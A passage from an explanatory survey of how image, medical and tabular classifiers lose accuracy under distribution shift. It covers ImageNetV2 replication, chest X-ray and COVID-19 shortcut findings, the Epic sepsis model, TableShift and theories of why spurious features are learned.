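The choice of training settings also affects the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. Koh and colleagues chose their settings by performance on separate shifted data, which slightly lowered the in-distribution scores, so they describe their published gaps as slight underestimates.

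### Harder examples, wrong labels and human scores

A classifier can score lower on a new test set because more of the labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the images in each set, but 2% of the original labels and 7% of the new ones are wrong. If label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, and the classifier never agrees with a wrong label, it scores 93.1% on the original set and 88.4% on the new one. Its score falls by almost five points even though it recognises the images equally well. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses only shifted test sets whose labels people have thoroughly reviewed. The paper notes possible label problems in one of them, ObjectNet, but cites a reanalysis that still found a substantial drop after allowing for them.

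An image can also have several correct labels. A photograph of a desk may show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet categories, but the usual score accepts only one of them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, accounted for this before comparing people with models. Three of them reviewed 182,597 predictions by 72 models on about 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the repeated collection, and marked each prediction correct or incorrect. Even when any correct label counted, the models' accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower on the new images.

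Five of the researchers then took the test themselves. They practised on other ImageNet images, wrote a guide to easily confused categories, and labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 images from each set. The best model, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% accuracy on the original images to 89.6% on the new ones. Four of the people scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on the new images, and the fifth scored 0.5 points higher. If blurrier images or worse labels had caused the model's drop, the people should have lost more accuracy than they did.

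This is good evidence against the idea that the new test set is simply harder, though it comes from a small group. With 1,000 images in each set, a real human loss of about two points is possible, but the models lost much more than that. Three of the labellers had seen the images during the earlier review, but they waited six months before training for the test, and the two who had never seen the images did just as well. A more basic limitation is that people and neural networks may find different things hard. As Shankar and colleagues say, the human scores prove that a classifier can do equally well on both sets. But the people had seen far more of the world than ImageNet, so their scores don't show that a model could learn to do this from the ImageNet training images alone.

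Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute more of the drop to scoring. They tested 315 models, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points when only one label per image counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point. They attribute this to ImageNetV2 having more images with multiple valid labels, about 48% compared with 16% in ImageNet by their estimate.

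But these two percentages come from different labelling projects, and may differ partly because one team accepted labels more generously. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar's team found several valid labels in 30.0% of a sample from ImageNet and 34.4% of a sample from ImageNetV2, a much smaller difference. If the newer labels were assigned more generously, accepting any of them favours the new images and makes the drop look too small. Many of the 315 models are also newer designs, some of which may really be more robust. Both teams agree that the usual scoring exaggerates the drop, but Anzaku and colleagues still find some difference between images with the same number of valid labels. Shankar's figures are the better guide to how much of the drop remains, at least for the older models, because the same people judged both sets by the same rules.

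### Measuring the shift with a classifier

Researchers can measure how different two datasets are without using the task's labels. They train a domain classifier to predict which dataset an example came from, then test it on examples it has not seen. If the datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guessing. Søgaard and colleagues used this method to compare the *Wall Street Journal* with Xinhua.

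The proxy A-distance turns the domain classifier's error into a measure of distance:

$$d_A = 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two datasets. Guessing gives ε = 0.5 and a distance of 0, an error of 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect domain classifier gives 2. The distance is only a proxy because it depends on the classifier, and a better one may find differences that a weaker one missed.

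Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, applied this to the official training and test split of a popular set of children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They ran the X-rays through an existing image network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell training images from test images. It reached an AUC of 0.697. When they shuffled the "training" and "test" labels, the AUC was 0.503, so the method was not finding differences where there were none. When they made their own split of the training images, keeping each patient on one side, the AUC was 0.542.

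The difference was much larger for healthy children. For normal X-rays, the proxy A-distance between the training and official test images was 1.226, so the domain classifier was wrong about 19% of the time. For pneumonia X-rays the distance was 0.395, an error of about 40%, and for the researchers' own split it was 0.117, or about 47%. The researchers found no near-duplicates across the official split at their main threshold. They could not determine the cause of the shift because the public files do not record how the hospital took and selected the images.

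The same study shows how ignoring an official split can inflate accuracy. Vangala and colleagues trained a program only on file properties, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not on the X-rays themselves. In cross-validation within the training images, it distinguished normal from pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. On the official test set it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. Evidently someone had stored or processed the two kinds of training image differently, and the difference did not carry over to the test set. Pooling all the images and splitting them at random puts the same clue in both the training and test sets. Two published papers that pooled the data report accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, while one of the strongest models in Vangala and colleagues' study reached 85.8% on the official test set. The papers used different models, so the split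 may not explain the whole difference, and the study did not establish that any neural network used the file clue.

The pattern of the networks' errors fits the measured shift. The model with the highest AUROC, 0.974, detected 99.6% of the pneumonia cases in the official test set but correctly classified only 62.6% of the healthy children. Part of the problem was the cut-off score for labelling an image as pneumonia, which the researchers had chosen using images from the training pool. With that cut-off, the models' balanced accuracy on the test set averaged 0.787. Moving the cut-off so that the models flagged an assumed share of the test images raised the average to 0.863, close to the 0.870 possible when the cut-off was chosen using the test labels. The models could therefore still rank the images quite well, and many of the errors came from a badly placed cut-off. Correcting it requires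 a good estimate of how common pneumonia is in the new data, which a hospital may not have.

A large distance does not imply a large loss of accuracy. If the new hospital printed its logo in the corner of every X-ray, the distance measured with a domain classifier could reach 2, even if the pneumonia classifier's predictions did not depend on that corner. Accuracy can also fall sharply when the distance is small, because the domain classifier uses only the inputs and would not detect a swap of the labels "cat" and "dog".

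### Dividing a drop into its causes

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of short texts and 75% of long texts correctly. In the original test set, 80% of the texts are short, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%. In the new data, only 20% are short. If nothing else has changed, accuracy should be 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%. If the measured accuracy is 70%, then 12 of the 21 lost points come from the new mix of lengths, and the other 9 come from lower accuracy on short texts, long texts, or both.

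This calculation weights the change in accuracy within each length by the new mix, and weighting by the old mix would divide the drop differently. Suppose accuracy on the new data is 90% for short texts and 65% for long ones, which gives the observed 70% overall. With the old mix, these accuracies would give 85%, so one could equally attribute 6 points of the drop to the changed relation and 15 to the new mix.

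Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the comparison on a third distribution, S, made up of inputs that are common in both datasets. Let P be the training distribution, Q the new one, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the classifier's average error on input x in each. The increase in error is then

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

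The terms on the right add up to the left-hand side because the intermediate quantities cancel. The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes only their relation to the label. The first term changes the inputs from P to S under the old relation, and the last changes them from S to Q under the new one.

To get S, Cai and colleagues weight each input in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its probabilities under P and Q. This formula gives 0.16 for both short and long texts, so S is half short and half long. On S, accuracy is 85% under the old relation and 77.5% under the new one. Of the 21-point drop, 6 points therefore come from the change in inputs from P to S (91 to 85), 7.5 from the changed relation (85 to 77.5), and 7.5 from the change in inputs from S to Q (77.5 to 70). The changed inputs account for 13.5 points in total.

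The weight is zero for any input that occurs in only one of the datasets. If the new data include book-length texts and the training distribution had none, nobody can say how accurate the classifier was on such texts before the shift, so the method attributes any extra errors on them to the changed inputs. With real data, p and q are not known directly, so Cai and colleagues estimate the weights with a domain classifier. If the datasets are of equal size, each training example is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from the new data, and each new example by its estimated probability of coming from the training data. Examples that the domain classifier cannot place count most. When the two datasets are almost perfectly distinguishable, there are few such examples and the estimate of the middle term becomes unreliable.

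Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using shifts they had partly constructed. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and label, and a new model trained on West Virginia data with education included scored 70% in Maryland. In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop mainly to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and adding older people raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

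The Maryland result also shows that whether a relation appears to have changed depends on which inputs were measured. People of the same age and occupation may have different chances of a job in the two states because their education differs, and the apparent change can shrink once education is included as an input. Similarly, the 9 points in the example with short and long texts might come from unfamiliar topics, with no change in the correct label for any text. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, although they found that their broad conclusions did not depend much on the choice of S.

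The method can also help explain why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, which trains a neural network to represent old and new data in ways that a domain classifier cannot tell apart. On satellite images from later years, DANN reduced the accuracy loss from changed inputs, as intended. But the relation between the network's representation and the correct label changed more than under ordinary training, and final accuracy was no better.

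## How much accuracy do image, medical and tabular classifiers lose on new data?

On tasks other than language, researchers have measured accuracy losses from about one percentage point to more than thirty. Benchmark builders chose many of these shifts because they reduce accuracy, and most of the models date from before 2025.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues repeated the collection of both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. For CIFAR-10, they took new candidate images from the same source with the same keywords, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr, used pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and gave crowdworkers the original instructions. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for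 ImageNet.

Every model did worse on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. VGG, an older and widely used design, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, and a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The loss on ImageNet was about as large as the gain from the previous five years of progress. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier test on new CIFAR-10 images, reported losses of 4 to 10 points.

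Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point. Repeated use of the same test images probably doesn't explain them either. Developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on those images, so the original scores might have been partly luck. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been through the most selection. But on CIFAR-10 they lost the least, on ImageNet the best models lost slightly less than AlexNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed on either dataset. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original ImageNet.

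The team had tried to prevent this by choosing new images whose selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. An image's selection frequency is the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it showed the category in question. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because only about ten workers had judged each image. This made the measured frequencies noisy, and choosing images by a noisy measurement introduces a bias.

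They explain it with coins. Suppose you flip a mix of fair coins and rigged coins that always land heads, ten times each. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Those coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land tails about half the time on later flips. Flickr's unfiltered pictures include many more poor examples than ImageNet does, so a high reading for a Flickr picture is more likely to be due to luck than the same reading for an ImageNet picture.

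In the simplest version of their model, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new images has the selection frequencies of ImageNet, where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the unfiltered pool. The rest have the selection frequencies of that pool. With α = β = 2, 29% of the new set is in effect unfiltered when there are ten workers per image, and 4% would be with 100.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new images, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

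So the replication is fairly weak evidence that classifiers fail on new images that are as easy as the old ones. But the correction does not change the fact that the classifiers were less accurate on the images Recht and colleagues collected, while the trained people Shankar and colleagues tested lost less than a percentage point on those images. The new images seem to have been harder for the models and for crowdworkers who only glanced at them, but barely harder for people who had studied the categories.

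### Blurred images, odd angles and newer models

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's test images, for example with noise or blur. They found that relative robustness, measured by how much accuracy a network loses to the damage, barely changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks, even though accuracy on undamaged images rose from 56.5% for AlexNet to 78.3% for ResNet-152.

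ObjectNet tests models on household objects seen from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Models lose substantial accuracy on it too, even allowing for the possible label problems mentioned earlier.

The gaps have since narrowed on most of these image tests. According to *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of distorted images, the older tests have become less challenging for the best models, which train on vast collections of web images. The small losses that Anzaku and colleagues found for some models on ImageNetV2 also suggest this, although their scoring may favour the new images. Researchers still use the older tests. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C.

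The improvement does not necessarily mean that the models are more robust to unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* points out that the older tests are out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet. A sketch of a dog is unlike ImageNet's photographs, but training data from the web probably includes many such sketches.

### Slides, camera traps and satellites

Koh and colleagues collected shifts that arise in actual use. They trained standard networks in the ordinary way and compared ID with OOD performance. Six of their ten datasets show the range:

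| Task | What differs in the OOD test | Measure | ID | OOD | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Differences in staining |
| Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Lighting, angle, background, mix of species |
| Classify land use from a satellite | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | New building; few training images from some regions |
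| Find heads of wheat | New countries | Average accuracy per photo session | 63.3 | 49.6 | Crop varieties, growing conditions |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Small differences between experiments |
| Detect toxic comments | One demographic group at a time | Average accuracy (ID), worst group (OOD) | 92.2 | 56.0 | A learned link between naming a group and toxicity |

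Macro F1 is the average of the species' F1 scores, which combine missed animals and false identifications, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

The evidence that the shift itself caused the drop is strongest for satellites, wheat and cells. Those rows use the mixed-to-test comparison, and a model trained on some of the new data did much better on the test, so the test images were not simply too hard. The tumour and camera rows compare scores on different images, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The tumour result also varied a lot between training runs that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital.

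In the comments row, the new test distribution contains only comments that mention one group and have one correct label, such as non-toxic comments that mention a religion. The classifier was right on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56% in one such subset, where random guessing would be right half the time. Part of that gap may be due to harder comments, but a moderator who relied on the overall accuracy would wrongly trust the classifier with that subset.

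Koh and colleagues list some real shifts that caused no drop in accuracy, including the Yelp review shift mentioned earlier and a change of location when recognising objects from a car.

How far these gaps have closed is less clear than it is for ImageNet. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested two recent tabular models on 14 datasets, including the tumour slides and toxic comments. For images and text, the tabular models received the output of large pretrained networks instead of the raw inputs. The paper describes the losses across the datasets as ranging from catastrophic to benign. The newer approach therefore still breaks down under some shifts, but this range doesn't show how much the loss on any one task in the table has changed.

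### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

A drop in accuracy between hospitals matters more when the classifier diagnoses patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and measured AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

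| Training data | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The drops in Indiana for the two single-hospital models were not, but that is weak evidence that the models worked equally well there. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the NIH model ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a serious loss or a modest gain.

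The model trained on both hospitals seemed by far the best, with an AUC of 0.931 on their combined patients, but it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others, and many of the comparisons that determine the combined AUC were between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

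The network could do this because it could identify where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They also built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the two rates were equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one rate was roughly ten times the other, performance rose on new patients from the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers changed only the suspected cause. It also shows that adding a second hospital to the training data can make the internal score more misleading.

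### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from data with an even worse version of this problem. All the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positives were 408 images from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH. The detectors did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

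DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler models had the same gap. Another was that the published images showed unusually visible disease, while some Spanish patients had tested positive without any signs in their lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

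They also changed the images directly. Chest X-rays usually carry a small marker, such as an L or R, to show which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any swap of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive source, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual images, but they show that features irrelevant to the disease could decide the diagnosis.

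Training on the Spanish data instead, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also produced a large drop on the other dataset. Even the score in new hospitals may have been too high. The difference in how patients were positioned was partly the same in both datasets, so a model could use it and still be right. A good external score is therefore weaker evidence when the new hospital shares such patterns with the old one.

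More careful data collection removes some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers built to detect particular shortcuts, and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a collection that passes a test for sharpness and contrast may still contain other shortcuts.

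### The Epic sepsis model

The COVID-19 detectors were mostly research projects, but hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis model from Epic, which sells patient-record software. The model warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because early treatment saves lives. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, and independent evaluations found that it performed poorly.

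The sepsis model's performance depended heavily on where evaluators tested it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic tools, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments, and found that they performed worse and much less consistently than the company had reported.

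Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees that each health system trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest is about equal to the best outside result for version 1. The studies cover different patients, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap has probably narrowed.

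Training a model on a hospital's own patients narrows the accuracy gap by avoiding much of the shift. This is sensible for a large hospital, but it is not evidence that a sepsis model now works well at other hospitals, and later changes in the hospital's patients or practices could still reduce the model's accuracy.

Despite the high AUCs, Version 2 still had low precision and produced many alerts, so staff would spend much of their time on patients without sepsis. The AUC can also depend on what counts as one prediction. According to the 2026 preprint, many evaluations count each patient once, for example by the highest score from a hospital stay, whereas a nurse has to act on the current score. Comparing the two versions' AUCs is fair only if both evaluations count predictions in the same way.

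### Loans, schools and incomes

The sepsis model works on tabular data, which consists of rows of named values such as a patient's age and blood pressure. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 tabular tasks and tested 19 methods on them. For each task, they trained and tuned boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables, and compared accuracy on groups seen in training with accuracy on new groups.

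The largest loss was 34.5 points, when a model that predicted whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly was used in other schools. A model that predicted whether people would repay a home equity loan lost 22.6 points on applicants with a different estimated level of risk. These losses are unusual even for this benchmark, where the median was 5.1 points. A model that predicted whether an employed adult earned at least $56,000 lost only 1.25 points in a new region of the United States. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so the benchmark excludes tasks with no loss.

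Classifiers tended to lose more accuracy on tasks where label frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. The four tasks with the largest changes also had the four largest losses. A change in label frequency can lower accuracy on its own if the classifier recognises one label better than the other.

Gardner and colleagues also measured concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and label, and found no clear connection with the losses. But this measure overlaps with the one for label frequency. If one label becomes rarer and the inputs that occur with each label stay the same, the probability of that label for a given input still changes, as in the medical example at the beginning. The correlation between label frequency changes and losses is also based on only 15 selected tasks and depends heavily on the four extreme ones. Methods designed for changes in label frequency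 did not remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy in both settings, which suggests that label frequency was not the only cause.

The evidence that the relation changes is better for census data. Cai and colleagues, for example, traced the drop between West Virginia and Maryland largely to a missing input, education. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studied 7,650 shifts between places in three real datasets, also attributes the change partly to missing variables, and adds that the original data may reveal little about the relation in the new place. A table with a dozen columns leaves out much that affects a person's income or insurance, so this problem may be more common in tables than in photographs, which usually show the object to be named.

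Newer tabular models have not clearly reduced the losses. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, with TabPFN v2, a pretrained network that can classify the rows of a new table without further training. The nine datasets came from TableShift and WhyShift, another benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate and concept shift, with a smaller lead under covariate shift. Both models scored lower under concept shift, but this was tested on different datasets, which may simply be harder.

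That comparison involved one version of one pretrained model. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests other models of this type on three TableShift tasks, including home equity loans and voting. It notes that developers still build these models assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution.

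## Why do classifiers learn patterns that fail outside the training data?

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the training examples, so any property of the input that lowers this error is useful, whether it is a shadow on the lung or the style of a letter in the corner of an X-ray. This is why the COVID-19 detectors reacted to the L and R markers. A core feature is a property whose relation to the label holds in all the settings the developer cares about. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in all of those settings.

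### When the spurious feature predicts better

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common labels using two features. The core feature agrees with the correct label 85% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agrees with it 95% of the time in training but only 10% of the time after a shift. Among examples with the same label, the two features are independent.

The best way to combine them is to add their log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more often a feature is right than wrong:

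$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.73\qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94$$

When the features disagree, the balance is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21 in favour of the spurious one, which is then right 77% of the time in training. When they agree, it makes no difference which one the classifier follows. The most accurate rule on the training distribution therefore always gives the spurious feature's answer. Out of 10,000 examples, the cases divide as follows:

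| Which feature is right | Training | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,075 | 850 |
| Only the spurious feature | 1,425 | 150 |
| Only the core feature | 425 | 7,650 |
| Neither | 75 | 1,350 |

The rule scores 95% before the shift and 10% after it, while a rule that used only the core feature would score 85% both times. Testing on a random split of the original data would therefore favor the rule that later fails, and more training data would only reinforce that choice.

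If the spurious feature had agreed with the label only 80% of the time in training, its log-odds would have been 1.39, and the best rule would have ignored it. But the log-odds of two independent spurious features of that strength add up to 2.77, which is enough to outweigh the core feature when both contradict it. An X-ray or a photograph can contain many such features.

According to *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), several earlier theories explain the failure by saying that reliable features don't fully determine the label, so the classifier also uses other patterns. This explanation suits tasks such as diagnosis, where even a perfect reading of the lungs leaves some doubt. It doesn't explain why a network would use the grass to recognise a cow, since the cow's shape is enough.

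### Shortcuts when the core feature is enough

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A classifier could label every training image correctly by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects' positions changed.

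All three rules had the same training error and would have scored the same on a random test set, so nothing in the data favored shape. Which rule the network learned depended on its design and training. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which checks for the same small patterns all over an image, could not have learned this particular shortcut.

Waterbirds is the standard illustration with photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds (*Group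 Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023).

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on these images in the ordinary way. It labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% with the training mix of backgrounds, but 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training gave 98.1% accuracy on the training mix, 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally, and 70.7% in the worst group. The two papers' worst-group accuracies differ by 10.7 points, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences on this benchmark.

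In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on bird images with random backgrounds. Its error on new images with random backgrounds was 2.1%, so the birds alone were enough for about 98% accuracy. The network still came to rely on the background when the background matched the bird in 127 of every 128 training images and was random in the rest, and its error on the same test rose to 18.2%.

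### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the cause in tasks that should be easy, where the core feature always determines the label and a straight boundary can separate the classes. The spurious feature has only two values and, for a given label, is independent of the core feature.

In the simplest version, the core feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the label, while the background usually matches it. A max-margin classifier draws the straight boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. In this case it gives the background no weight, however strong the correlation, as long as there are some exceptions. So a correlation in the data does not by itself explain the failure.

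The result changes if some birds are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a core measurement is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the background counts as +1 for water and −1 for land. Most birds are on their usual background, so that large group is likely to contain more odd-looking birds. Let the most ambiguous bird on a usual background measure 0.5 in the correct direction, and the most ambiguous on an unusual one measure 2. A boundary that uses only the core measurement passes within 0.5 of the nearest example. The max-margin classifier instead computes

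$$\text{score}=0.8\times\text{core}+0.6\times\text{background}$$

which doubles that distance to 1 and still gets every training example right. But a waterbird that measures 0.5 and appears on land now scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier calls it a landbird.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let κ be the size of the core-feature weights needed to separate only the examples with unusual backgrounds, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples. They call a large gap between these two sizes a geometric skew. With the background coded as ±1, its weight satisfies

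$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\kappa}-1$$

If κ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6, so changing the background moves the score by at least 1.2. This is enough to reverse the predicted labels of the nearest training examples, which score only 1. If κ is 1, the weight cannot be above zero. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the required weights grew with the number of examples, so a small minority of exceptions produces a small κ. The researchers suspect, but don't prove, that the weights grow because larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

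Gradient descent, the usual training method, causes a second problem. It changes the weights in many small steps, and at first every example has about equal influence on them. If the background matches the label in 95% of examples, those examples raise the background's weight and the other 5% lower it, so that weight at first grows 90% as fast as the core feature's. Later, the examples that the classifier already gets right have much less influence, so training is slow to correct the background's weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew.

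They prove that, without a geometric skew, the background's influence relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. Their upper bound is also proportional to the spurious feature's log-odds, which are 2.94 for 95% agreement and zero for 50%.

One experiment separated statistical skew from geometric skew in real networks. It used two copies of each training image, one with a spurious clue that matched the label and one with a clue that contradicted it. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the nearest examples where they are, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the clue than networks trained without the duplicates, both for digits and for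 CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for the statistical skew, because only the frequencies had changed.

In another experiment, they made a classifier fail even though colour had no apparent correlation with the label. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test images green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 points. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. A developer who checked only whether colour predicted the label would have missed this correlation.

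The proofs cover linear classifiers on easy tasks, where a classifier trained on data with neither skew does not rely on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways too.

### A preference for simple features

Classifiers may also learn patterns that fail outside the training data because networks learn simple features and ignore complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it as accurately as possible. One piece is enough when a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, while five alternating bands of positives and negatives take four.

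In one experiment, researchers trained networks on images made by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits left the outputs with no relation to the label. The photographs could also be learned from, since one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

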